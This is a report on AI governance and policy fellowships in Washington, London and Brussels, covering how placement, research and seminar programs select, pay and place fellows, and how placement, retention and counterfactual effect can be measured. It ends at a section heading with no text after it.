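# AI governance and policy fellowships: how they work, where they lead and who they serve

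## What an AI policy fellowship is and why these programs exist

An AI policy fellowship is a temporary, usually paid program that brings people into AI governance work or teaches the subject to people who already make policy. AI governance means the laws, institutions, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Nonprofits and think tanks run most of the programs, often with foundation money. They are most common in the United States, so most of the examples in this report come from Washington, DC.

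The term "AI policy fellowship" covers very different programs. A fellow may be a technologist who spends a year on the staff of a Senate committee at a salary of $130,000, or a congressional aide who attends discussions over drinks on six Thursday evenings, the format of the R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* in the summer of 2026.

### Three kinds of program

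A placement fellowship pays a person to work full time in a host office, such as a congressional committee, an agency or a think tank. In a research fellowship, a fellow carries out a policy research project at the organization that runs the program. A policy seminar is a part-time course of readings and discussions, often for people who already hold policy jobs.

| | Placement fellowship | Research fellowship | Policy seminar |
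|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The program pays the salary; the host office usually pays none of it | The program pays a stipend | The program covers the course; participants live on their ordinary salaries |
| Who supervises | The host office | A researcher from the organization or its network | Nobody directs daily work; session leaders guide discussion |
| How long | Six months to two years, full time | About three months, full time | Roughly six to twelve weeks, a few hours a week |
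| What the fellow leaves with | Experience of a policy job, contacts and sometimes an offer | A piece of research and a supervisor who knows the fellow's work | Background knowledge, contacts and often a short memo |

The Horizon Fellowship, which places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, follows a fairly typical path for a placement program. *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), Binghamton University's repost of the program's own call, gives the timetable for the 2027 class. Applications were due by the end of August 2026, and selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Fellows train part time and remotely from January to March, talk to possible hosts in April and May, and usually start work in the summer. Horizon pays them, but the host office directs their work. Critics of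 this split warn of capture, in which a public body comes to serve an outside group that pays for or trains its staff.

The research path is shorter and more academic. The DC Winter Fellowship 2027 at GovAI, a think tank that began at Yale, runs from January 18 to April 9 and pays $21,000. Fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a proposal with a supervisor, whom they meet every week. They might produce a report, a journal article, an op-ed or a blog post. Fellows choose their own topics, which committee staff rarely get to do.

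GovAI also runs a seminar, the U.S. AI Policy Program, which met from September to December 2026. It is free and open to executive and legislative branch staff and to think-tank researchers. GovAI asks for three hours of reading a week and two hours of discussion after work. Participants may list the program on a résumé only if they attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an interview-based exam. The Foundation for American Innovation's Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship is a similar eight-week course for conservative policy professionals, with a $1,500 stipend for participants whose ethics offices allow it. Most people keep the same job throughout a seminar, so job titles are a poor guide to whether it had any effect.

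### The shortage

All of these programs start from the premise that government has too few people who understand AI. The statistic usually cited is the share of new AI PhDs who go into government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), using an annual survey of computing departments, put that share at 1.96% in the United States and Canada in 2024, compared with almost 63% for industry. The government share was 0.7% in 2021, so the "less than 1%" that still appears in fundraising material is out of date. The share is also a crude measure of government's AI expertise, since plenty of useful AI policy staff have no doctorate in the subject.

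Pay is one obstacle. In 2025 the median legislative assistant in a House member's office earned $80,110 and the median legislative director $122,657, in 2026 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). AI companies offer far more, plus stock. The fellowships also pay more than Congress does. Horizon's standard base salary for 2027 is $130,000, so a fellow who later joins a House office may well take a pay cut.

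Slow hiring is another. *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, a post by Starr, the chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's HR agency, reports that the average federal hire takes 87 days. The official target is 80 days, so meeting it would make little difference. The agency's own recruitment drive, the U.S. Tech Force, illustrates the difficulty better because it largely removed pay as an obstacle, offering early-career technologists $150,000 to $200,000. It aimed for 1,000 recruits, possibly by the end of March 2026. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported 180 to 200 hires, of whom ten had started work.

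Earlier government programs were small too. LawAI's *US Tech Force* reports about 250 hires for the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge between October 2023 and October 2024, and 70 fellows for the 2024 class of the U.S. Digital Corps, a program for early-career technologists. As of May 2026, the Digital Corps had not brought in a class since Donald Trump returned to office. Nextgov/FCW reported that federal downsizing in 2025 had pushed out almost 20,000 technology workers. Some of the shortage is therefore recent and caused by the government's own decisions rather than by competition from Silicon Valley.

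The problem in Congress is different, because its staff are generalists with little time. In *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019. The average legislative staffer worked on two to six issue areas every day, and average tenure on Capitol Hill was 3.1 years. The surveys predate ChatGPT, but the workload probably hasn't eased since. In written testimony to a House committee, Noveck (2025) said that committee staffs are roughly 40% smaller than in 1980 and that the expert agencies serving Congress have shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s.

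It is harder to establish how many of these people know technology. The 2018 Marginal Revolution blog post *American government sentences to ponder* quotes a count by Travis Moore, who founded a technology fellowship, in which seven of 3,500 legislative staff had formal technical training. The count is eight years old, and Moore had a program to promote, but staff have reported a similar problem. *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (Kornberg and Kinsella, 2023) cites a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior congressional staffers called access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise very important, while 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

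Congressional staff now have to deal with AI whether or not they are ready. In Transformer's mid-2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation describes staffers who arrive with a single instruction, "my boss wants to do something on AI." When offices lack their own knowledge, AI companies supply it through briefings. More briefings from other people might not help much. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center attributed the problem to the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb, and noted that offices valued fellows as translators. This is probably the best argument for placing a person in the office rather than sending another report.

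Spending public money on Congress's own workings is unpopular with voters, so nonprofits design and run most efforts to improve them, according to *Expertise Acquisition in Congress* (Fong, Lowande and Rauh, 2023). This may explain why outsiders pay for fellows. The paper also borrows a distinction from labor economics between expertise that is useful mainly to the current employer and expertise that is general. Workers won't pay to acquire the first kind, but they will pay for the second because it gets them better jobs elsewhere, and their employer must then raise their pay or lose them. Fong and colleagues studied training in how to oversee the executive branch, which turned out to be mostly employer-specific. AI expertise looks much closer to general. If so, the theory implies that a fellowship can bring experts into Congress, but Congress will still struggle to keep them at its usual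 salaries.

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships are broadly good, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on the private sector for brain power "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself." Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, made a similar point in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), saying that government needs this expertise permanently in-house and that fellowships are too small to meet the need.

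### A short history

Fellows paid by outside sponsors have worked in congressional offices since the 1970s, when scientific societies, most prominently the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), began sending scientists there. Congress was also building its own expertise. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote about 750 reports over 23 years before Congress abolished it in the 1990s. The fellowships continued and grew in number. A list that the U.S. Senate (2026) updated in January includes dozens of sponsored programs, with chemists, statisticians, geologists, veterinarians and the armed services among the sponsors.

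Programs for technologists came later. Moore founded TechCongress in 2015 after six years as the top legislative adviser to Representative Henry Waxman. He told The Fulcrum that Congress already had fellows in health and education but none in technology.

AI-specific programs grew out of a small research field. GovAI dates from 2016 and published its first research agenda in 2018. In 2019 Zwetsloot was helping to hire for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University, and kept meeting applicants who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring policy people and teaching them the basics of AI was safer, but Zwetsloot thought this was a waste and found few programs to send the technical applicants to. The think tank's main funder, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), agreed to try out a fellowship. Most of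 Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Open Philanthropy incubated the project and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class, after which the project, Horizon, became a separate nonprofit. Conservative organizations have since built their own programs. The Foundation for American Innovation advertised 20 places for the summer of 2026 in its seminar, then called the *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship*.

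Demand in late 2026 is strong. By mid-2026, state legislators had introduced 1,346 AI bills in 48 states, by Transformer's count. New York and Illinois laws on developers of the most advanced models take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Three major proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law, but any such regulator would need technical staff.

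### Placement, retention and effect

Whether fellowships work is a separate matter from whether anyone needs them, and three different measures tend to run together here.

The placement rate is the share of selected fellows who find a host office. Horizon reports a rate of nearly 100%. The rate reflects how well a program matches fellows to offices, and it should be high because the office gets a full-time worker without paying the salary. It doesn't show what fellows do later in their careers.

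Retention is the share of former fellows still working in policy, government or the AI field at a stated time after the program. Horizon reports in its call that over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles, but it gives no date when anyone checked whether they were still in those roles.

The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to the fellows and what would have happened to the same people without the fellowship. Nobody can observe that second history, so researchers have to estimate it from people who did not become fellows. The trouble is that the two groups differ from the start. A selection effect is a difference in outcomes that arises because a program picks people who would have done well anyway. In its simplest form:

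observed gap = counterfactual effect + selection effect

In a hypothetical program, 90% of fellows work in policy two years later, compared with 60% of rejected applicants. If 80% of the fellows would have found policy jobs without the fellowship, it accounts for 10 points of the 30-point gap, and selection accounts for the other 20.

These programs probably have a large selection effect, because they choose fellows partly for their willingness to stay in public service. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon has to choose people who are willing to work for public-sector salaries in the long run. That is sensible given the program's mission, but it also means that retention would be high even if the fellowship changed nobody's plans.

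Congressional training has the same problem. Fong and colleagues found that staffers who took oversight training stayed in Congress substantially longer than those who did not. But they also found that offices whose member would return for another term sent 36% more staffers to the training than offices whose member was in a final term. Staff in the returning offices were much more likely to stay anyway. At the end of the next year, 68% of those working for winning members were still in Congress, compared with 30% of those whose member had lost or retired. At least part of the raw difference in tenure could therefore have arisen without the training.

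All three measures appear in Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluation written when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows. It reports 100% placement and 100% retention, but concludes that it is too early to evaluate the effect on careers with confidence. The fellows whom the evaluators interviewed felt that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of an effect, although people are not very reliable judges of what they would otherwise have done, particularly when discussing a program that paid them.

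Programs are the natural source for figures on how many fellows found hosts and what jobs they took next. Outsiders can check these figures by counting alumni from public profiles, using the same date and definition for every program. But profiles go out of date, and when someone has attended several programs, each can claim credit for that person's success. (GovAI's seminar, for instance, admits people who are already on placement fellowships.) Only the older science and technology fellowships can provide evidence about careers over decades, and their alumni faced a rather different job market from today's, in which employers compete for AI specialists.

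Estimating the counterfactual effect requires a comparison group, usually finalists who reached the last stage of selection but did not become fellows. Finalists resemble fellows far more than applicants in general do, but the comparison is still biased to the extent that interviewers in the last round can identify who would have succeeded anyway. Assessing capture instead requires funding records, press investigations and ethics rules, which show who paid for a fellow, what the fellow worked on and what the law allowed.

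## Placement fellowships in legislatures, agencies and think tanks

Horizon and TechCongress both run placement fellowships in Washington. Their fellows attend some of the same events and sometimes work for the same committees, but the programs' terms differ enough that a person could easily qualify for only one. Talos has copied the model in Brussels. It has found it easier to place fellows in think tanks than in governments, apparently in part because most of its money has come from one American donor.

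### How Horizon places its fellows

Applicants to Horizon choose one of three tracks: Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. Besides the interviews and the paid work test, the process includes blind grading of application materials, according to a notice for the 2026 class by Ogar (2025). Applicants need no policy experience or particular degree, but they do need to show that they know a technology well, whether through a job, coursework or serious self-study. Past fellows include historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers, according to the 2027 call that Binghamton University reposted.

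The Horizon Institute for Public Service planned to make most of its offers for 2027 by the end of November 2026. Training then takes ten weeks, according to a Horizon listing. Fellows can keep their jobs or finish their degrees during the training, which ends with a weekend in Washington where they meet people who already work in technology policy.

Horizon fellows decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon makes introductions, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. The host decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows receive several. Past hosts include the Commerce and State departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Fellows are paid only once their placements start, usually in the summer, so someone who applied in August 2026 will probably wait about ten months for a first paycheck. Horizon also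 runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people with government or policy experience who can start sooner in an executive branch office.

The 2027 class has three levels, including a new senior level. The table compares them with the two levels in the 2027 listing from TechCongress (2026).

| Level | Usual experience | Length of term | Pay, at an annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under three years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
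| Horizon fellow | Three or more years, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 or more years, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |
| TechCongress fellow | Two to six years, including graduate study | 10 months | $78,000 |
| TechCongress senior fellow | Eight or more years | 12 months | $100,600 |

Horizon adds a $17,000 stipend in place of benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. Some fellows renew for a second term, so a placement can last two years. The 2027 rate for ordinary fellows is 15% higher than the $113,000 that Opportunity Desk reports for the 2026 class.

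Junior fellows can work only at think tanks, though this rule seems to be either new or flexible. Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* profiles Charlie Mlcek, a 2025 economics graduate who went straight from college to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a Horizon fellow, which Mlcek describes as a first for the program.

Fellows must have the right to work in the United States and must live in the Washington area during the placement. All jobs in the 2027 call are in Washington, so a person who wants to work on AI policy in a state capital would need a different program.

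In a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and another 35 fellows in that year's class, its largest so far. Its 2027 call mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni, which is consistent with those figures. The placement rate fell from 100% in the 2026 call to "nearly 100%" in the 2027 call, presumably because at least one fellow did not find a host. This is little cause for concern in a growing program, since a rate of exactly 100% would have been hard to maintain.

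### How TechCongress differs

TechCongress' main program places fellows only in Congress and recruits technologists. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, all its fellows have worked professionally on creating or analyzing technology, or on putting technology policy into practice. A computer science degree helps but isn't essential. The program recently began reserving one or two places for people from fields such as energy, government modernization and science funding.

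TechCongress fellows must be US citizens or be eligible for DACA, the program that protects from deportation some immigrants who arrived as children. Permanent residents can't apply, though they can apply to Horizon. TechCongress doesn't require a security clearance, but it warns that committees whose work requires clearances may be reluctant to take a fellow.

TechCongress applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo, and they submit a résumé without their name or photo so that the first reviewers don't know who they are. Two interviews follow, of 20 and 45 minutes, and then reference checks. TechCongress doesn't forbid applicants to use AI, but it notes that everyone has access to the same language models. Its founder, Travis Moore, says in New America's *Bringing Tech Talent to the Halls of Congress* that it typically gets 200 to 300 applications per cycle. If that still holds,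 it accepts roughly 5% to 8% of applicants.

The biggest practical difference is that TechCongress fellows have to leave their jobs and move to Washington before they know who their boss will be, while Horizon fellows can stay put until an offer arrives. TechCongress fellows arrive in January and spend three weeks learning how Congress works before they start looking for an office. In 2026, the orientation ended with a reception on Capitol Hill where fellows met staff from interested offices, and interviews ran through February and March (TechCongress, 2026). Meeting in person probably helps both sides judge the fit.

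TechCongress (2025) aimed to recruit 20 fellows for 2026, after placing 14 in 2025. Sixteen arrived, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists hosts for 15 of them. The sixteenth has a biography in *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows*, which gives no host and no explanation. TechCongress tells applicants that no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but that statement may be old, because it refers to a total of 95 fellows, whereas Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) put the number at 140.

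The programs also pay similar people very differently. A computer scientist fresh from a five-year PhD would be an early-career fellow at TechCongress, at an annual rate of $78,000, and a full fellow at Horizon, at $130,000. Either program might place them on the same committee. TechCongress pays its early-career fellows for ten months, so they receive $65,000, plus up to $425 a month towards health insurance and some help with moving costs. TechCongress' *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* gives a senior stipend of $96,750, which rose by only 4% for 2027.

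### Why Brussels is different

The Talos Network's fellowship grew out of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. The launch post, *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, addressed supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The program accepted only EU citizens and aimed to give them a head start in European technology policy. A later version, described in APSIA's *Training for Good EU Tech Policy Fellowship*, lasted eight months. Fellows studied remotely for two months and attended two bootcamps in Brussels, each a week long. Some then spent four to six months at a think tank, and the others got help finding a job.

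The Talos Network has kept most of this design. For its spring 2026 class, it asked shortlisted applicants to complete a 90-minute test task and a half-hour automated interview before they spoke to a member of staff. Fellows took an online course from late January to mid-March and spent a week in Brussels, and placements ran from April to October. Talos no longer requires applicants to be EU citizens, but it strongly prefers those who are, because many of the most important jobs in EU institutions are open only to EU citizens.

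Fellows on Talos's placement track may also have to interview with a host. Those who don't find a host move to the training track, where they get the course and the week in Brussels but no paid job. Talos tells applicants that they might not be placed, whereas Horizon and TechCongress advertise near-universal placement.

The placements are much cheaper than American ones. In a fundraising post, the Talos Network puts the cost at €20,000 for a six-month junior placement and €50,000 for a year-long senior one. Talos planned to start the senior program in 2026 for people with at least ten years of experience. Its main fellowship trains around 50 people a year, and Talos places the strongest.

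The same post names 13 hosts, nearly all of them think tanks or advocacy groups. The closest to a government body is OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of an intergovernmental organization. The one British host is the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute in London. The list is incomplete, but it looks quite different from Horizon's, which includes federal departments and Senate committees.

Talos attributes part of the difficulty to its funding, most of which has historically come from Coefficient Giving. It reports that European governments and think tanks can be wary of outside staff whose pay comes entirely from a single US donor. Some have regulations or internal rules against such arrangements. Talos therefore sought €200,000 from other donors to pay for placements in European government institutions.

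This explanation is plausible, but it comes from an organization that was asking for money to solve the problem. Talos lists the importance of the funding source as an open question, and its early evidence suggests that the source matters for some roles but is not decisive for all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a later recommended grant of $129,000, published in July. That gives Talos a second donor, but the institute is also American and is one of the 13 hosts.

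Congress has hosted fellows with outside sponsors for decades. The European Commission has its own entry route, the Blue Book traineeship, which *Getting into the European Commission through the Blue Book* recommends to Europeans who want to work there. The traineeship has nationality quotas. Italian applicants often far outnumber their quota, and all non-EU citizens compete for about 40 places. A Talos placement is mostly a way to gain experience and contacts near the EU institutions before applying to them, while a Horizon fellow can start inside the US government.

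Placements at think tanks are closer to research. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) describes three Talos-funded placements at the Brussels think tank. One fellow joined a team that writes scenarios about the future of AI, another worked on policy research and outreach, and the third, who had a machine learning background, researched AI safety and EU policy.

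### What fellows do at work

Congressional fellows do much the same work as other staff. They read bills, follow the news, meet people who want something from the office and advise colleagues on technology. They also write memos that summarize an issue for a member of Congress and recommend what to do. Some help organize hearings, draft legislation or write oversight letters, which demand information from agencies and companies. Mlcek expected to pitch ideas for bills, letters and hearings to committee members.

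Ten of the 15 TechCongress fellows with listed hosts in 2026 work for individual members, and five work for committees. Nine have portfolios that explicitly include AI. A fellow with Representative Julie Fedorchak covers the electricity side of AI, including transmission lines and data centers, and a fellow with the House Select Committee on China works on AI, semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics. Other fellows do work that has little to do with AI. One works mainly on consumer privacy, and another helps the House Appropriations Committee run its public proceedings more efficiently.

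That last job is a bit surprising, since TechCongress tells applicants they will probably advise on technology policy rather than on the office's own use of technology. Senator Mark Warner's office also has its fellow helping to develop AI tools for staff research alongside policy work, so some hosts evidently want a technologist for both.

Technical knowledge is easiest to use in hearings. TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to organize the Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified, and with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies. "Helping" could mean almost anything from arranging logistics to writing the questions, and projects of this size involve many staff, so these examples are better evidence of fellows' access than of their influence. Moore told The Fulcrum that offices investigating a company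 or agency often can't tell when they are "being stonewalled", and that a fellow who knows the technology can ask a better follow-up question.

*A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, the most detailed account of a placement, describes work that had almost nothing to do with technology. Cook describes joining Representative Darrell Issa's office in 2021 after a decade in the army. Cook had pitched a plan to reform the patent office with blockchain and to amend Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Cook's first day was August 15, the day Kabul fell. A colleague who handled foreign affairs remembered Cook's military background and asked for help with Afghanistan.

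Cook spent the early part of the fellowship helping evacuate people from the country. By Cook's count, the office directly helped 74 Americans leave. Cook felt guilty about neglecting technology policy until Moore wrote to all the fellows to encourage those who were helping with the evacuation. Cook later worked on technology, including a digital forensics investigation for an oversight case and the security of the electrical grid.

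Few fellows will face anything so dramatic, but Cook's story shows that a host office can give a fellow selected for their knowledge of AI whatever work is most urgent that week. Fellows don't fully control which office they join either. Victoria Houed, who applied for a fellowship in 2019, told Roll Call of hoping to work on consumer protection and ending up in the office of the Speaker of the House.

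Agency placements involve more technical analysis and less legislative work. TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, a separate program now closed to applications, aimed to place experienced AI specialists in federal agencies for a year starting in late summer 2024. Their planned tasks included preparing threat assessments, helping to test AI models' capabilities, drafting technical guidelines and advising agencies' chief AI officers. Fellows had to pass a federal background check before starting.

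### What each side gives up, and what happens afterwards

A host gets a full-time specialist at little or no salary cost, and can see the person's work for months before deciding whether to hire them. Talos reports that many of its partner organizations have taken fellows in every class since 2022 and regard the program as their best source of permanent recruits. The main burden on hosts is supervision. TechCongress fellows report directly to a senior member of staff, such as a legislative director, who has to teach these technical experts legislative procedures such as committee markup.

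A commenter on Talos's fundraising post asked whether its fellows do more good than the people the hosts would otherwise have hired. This is a fair question, especially for think tanks with money to hire junior researchers anyway. It applies less to a congressional office with no vacancy and no budget for a technologist, which might have nobody to do the work without a fellow.

Fellows give up security and often seniority. Cook dropped out of late-stage interviews for a national security job at a Fortune 50 technology company to look for work in Congress. The fellowship meant moving a family with two small children to Washington for a year, with no promise of a job at the end, and reporting to much younger staff. People leaving well-paid technology jobs also lose income, though less at Horizon's current rates.

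They may also have to give up outside interests. TechCongress requires fellows to sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest, counting the financial interests of a partner or dependent. This matters because fellows' most useful experience often comes from the companies that Congress oversees. One 2026 fellow led teen content safety for the Facebook app and now works on online safety and AI governance for Senator Brian Schatz. Another led work on responsible AI at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and now covers AI and antitrust for the House Judiciary Committee's minority staff.

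When the outside money ends, the host has to pay the fellow from its own budget or lose them. TechCongress starts preparing fellows for this halfway through the term, with job-search advice and later a few sessions with a career coach. Senior fellows can receive an extra month of stipend while they write about their experience and look for work, and early-career fellows can receive two extra weeks. Horizon's optional second term gives fellows more time, but it also lets a host put off deciding whether the job is worth paying for.

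Five of the 2025 TechCongress fellows became full-time congressional staff. One joined Senator Cynthia Lummis's office as a policy adviser on AI, export controls and data center permits, which is roughly the outcome the program is meant to produce. Another became a legislative assistant to Representative Jan Schakowsky, with a broader portfolio that includes labor, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection and telecommunications as well as emerging technology.

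## Research fellowships at think tanks and existential-risk centers

Research fellows usually spend nine to twelve weeks on one project and hope to leave with something to publish, whereas placement fellows work on whatever their host office currently needs. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a nonpartisan think tank, run two of the main research programs. ERA in Cambridge and Pivotal in London run two more, which began as summer fellowships on existential risks, meaning threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. RAND, a much larger research organization, has also had technology policy fellows, but the posts it now advertises look more like ordinary jobs.

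### How a short fellowship runs

The wait between applying and starting can be twice as long as the fellowship. GovAI set a deadline of July 12, 2026 for its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, which starts in London on January 18. Applicants whose written answers pass the first reading take a 20-minute automated test of abstract reasoning. Those who do well get a paid work test in August, then an interview and reference checks in September, and GovAI makes its decisions in October. IAPS screens applicants with a written task, a short recorded interview and a live interview.

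The programs match fellows with mentors in different ways. GovAI chooses the fellows first and then finds each a supervisor from its staff or network. IAPS also chooses fellows first, but mentors have the final say on whom they take, and most fellows join their mentor's existing work. Pivotal Research also used to match fellows after selecting them, but in 2025 its *Applications Open* announced a "mentor-first" model, in which people apply to work with particular researchers. This makes the application more like one for a small research job. It probably suits people who already know which problem they want to work on, but it disadvantages strong applicants whose interests no mentor shares.

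GovAI fellows get two weeks, a sixth of the program, to settle on a question, but a poor choice can waste much more time. *Advice to junior AI governance researchers* warns that someone who sets out to "figure out what to do about open-source risks" may think for months and produce nothing specific. It recommends deciding early what the final product should look like, and it advises anyone who needs a finished piece of research to put that work ahead of other projects.

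Fellows spend most of the remaining time on research, drafting and weekly meetings with their mentor. In *My reflections on doing a research fellowship*, a former fellow describes sending short documents to outside experts in AI governance and law, with a note on what feedback would help and a promise that reading would take 15 to 20 minutes. The fellow then discussed the experts' comments with the mentor, and together they slowly turned a "messy, ambiguous space" into something more concrete. A research manager monitored the research process and the fellow's use of time. This division of supervision makes sense because the best mentors tend to be busy and a research manager doesn't need to be an expert on every topic. Fellows also comment on each other's work at work-in-progress meetings.

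ERA's *Alumni outcomes* outlines one project from start to finish. Claire Dennis came to Cambridge in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, with a background in climate change and AI policy. Dennis wanted to know what part the United Nations might play in governing AI. The resulting report, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, focused somewhat more narrowly on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Dennis wrote it with collaborators from the Simon Institute and from UN University, the UN's research institution. Co-authors like these probably helped the report's chances of reaching UN officials as much as anything in the text. Dennis then looked for work at the UN and in the US government while co-writing a paper on international AI governance, and later became a Research Scholar at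 GovAI.

As Dennis's case suggests, the job search overlaps with the research. IAPS fellows receive weekly coaching on careers and project management throughout the program and present their projects in the final week. GovAI encourages fellows to discuss their next jobs with its staff and network. Several programs also offer extensions, so fellows often stay past the official end date.

### GovAI's tracks and its year-long post

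GovAI runs fellowships in London and Washington on the same dates. The London fellowship pays £12,000, and GovAI can sponsor a three-month visa. The Washington fellowship pays more, $21,000, but fellows must already have the right to work in the United States.

GovAI's *DC Fellowship 2025/26* announced the Washington edition as a new branch of the existing program. It now has summer and winter classes of about 20, and GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) features 16 fellows from the latest class. GovAI presents this edition as bipartisan and promises fellows from a range of political backgrounds, which it does not emphasize in London. It welcomes promising undergraduates and can sometimes arrange part-time fellowships for government staff and think-tank researchers already in Washington.

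London fellows choose between a research track, which works much like the Washington program, and an applied track, working on projects that GovAI or a partner organization has proposed. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, partners in summer 2026 included the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Past fellows have organized a series of events, designed training for policymakers, written policy memos, automated office work and planned an AI safety organization's branding. GovAI also lists two funders, Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, among earlier partners, so some applied fellows may have spent their three months on projects for funders.

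GovAI's applied track is mainly for future operations staff, communications staff and program managers, whom GovAI describes as some of the hardest people to find in the field at the moment. The track's name is a little misleading, since people who want to present research to policymakers are directed to the research track because GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement.

The Research Scholar post is salaried and lasts a year. GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), a job listing from July, gives typical pay of £75,000 to £103,500 in London and $100,000 to $165,000 in Washington. The short fellowships pay the equivalent of about £52,000 and $91,000 a year. Scholars have a supervisor and a second mentor, and are free to do research, advise policymakers or start something new. Past scholars have gone on secondment to governments, helped shape AI companies' safety frameworks and launched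 organizations.

GovAI doesn't renew Research Scholars' contracts, but scholars can apply to become Research Fellows, who are experienced staff on renewable two-year contracts. A Research Fellow is therefore senior to a Research Scholar, and both are senior to a Winter Fellow on the research track. The word "fellow" alone on a résumé doesn't show how senior someone was.

### IAPS and RAND

The IAPS fellowship grew from 12 fellows in 2024 to the 29 in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows*. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, but IAPS expects to take up to 45 in spring 2027.

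According to IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, the spring class runs from February 22 to May 14. Fellows receive $18,000 and senior fellows $24,000, up from $15,000 and $22,000 in summer 2026. They may work in Washington, in London or remotely, and those who use either office get another $3,000. IAPS can't sponsor work visas, though it can legally employ people in many countries.

All fellows spend the first two weeks together in Washington, and IAPS helps pay for their travel and accommodation. They meet their mentors, plan their projects, learn about AI systems and attend policy briefings and social events. These two weeks may be the most valuable part of the program for fellows who spend the next ten working from home in another country. IAPS reports that fellows who stay in Washington rate the relationships they form in the office among the program's main benefits.

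Like GovAI, IAPS has a research track and an applied track. Research fellows try to finish something publishable, while applied fellows might run a workshop, help assess grant applications or work on a memo. IAPS fellows have less freedom than GovAI fellows, because most work on a mentor's existing agenda, in areas such as chip export controls and AI-enabled cyberattacks. IAPS accepts only a few independent proposals per class. Working on a mentor's agenda lets fellows contribute to an ongoing project without having to come up with one in two weeks.

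The 2026 class varies widely in experience. Ten of the 28 are senior fellows, including Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO who led its work on a global agreement on AI ethics, and Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior Army personnel official who has also worked at Facebook and Airbnb. The class also includes Randy Chang, a second-year undergraduate studying mathematics and political science.

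These fellows must need different things. Chang might learn how to write for policymakers, but Bourcicot presumably did not come for that, having worked in national security and technology policy for more than 20 years. Bourcicot worked with The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, on implementing state AI safety laws and bringing senior people together to develop ways to verify how others use AI. For someone this experienced, the fellowship is a quick way to move into a new specialty.

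RAND's program was longer from the start. *Technology and Security Policy Fellows* describes posts that typically lasted six months, with renewals for up to three years, and were open to everyone from undergraduates to mid-career professionals. The fellows worked for the Technology and Security Policy Center. RAND has since created the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which builds on the work of that center and another and advertises for "residents".

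The residency seems to have replaced the fellowship, and it is a more senior post. Applicants for RAND's *AI Policy Resident* position need a record of rigorous research and the ability to manage, or contribute substantially to, complex projects. Few students could meet these requirements. Residents lead or contribute to research on AI security, follow new laws, brief outside audiences and support senior staff. The advertised pay for RAND's *AI Policy Research Resident* position is $88,000 to $211,900, and the top of that range is above the $190,000 starting point for Horizon's senior fellows. One of the shorter programs is probably a better first step for someone unsure whether they would like policy research.

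### From existential risk to AI

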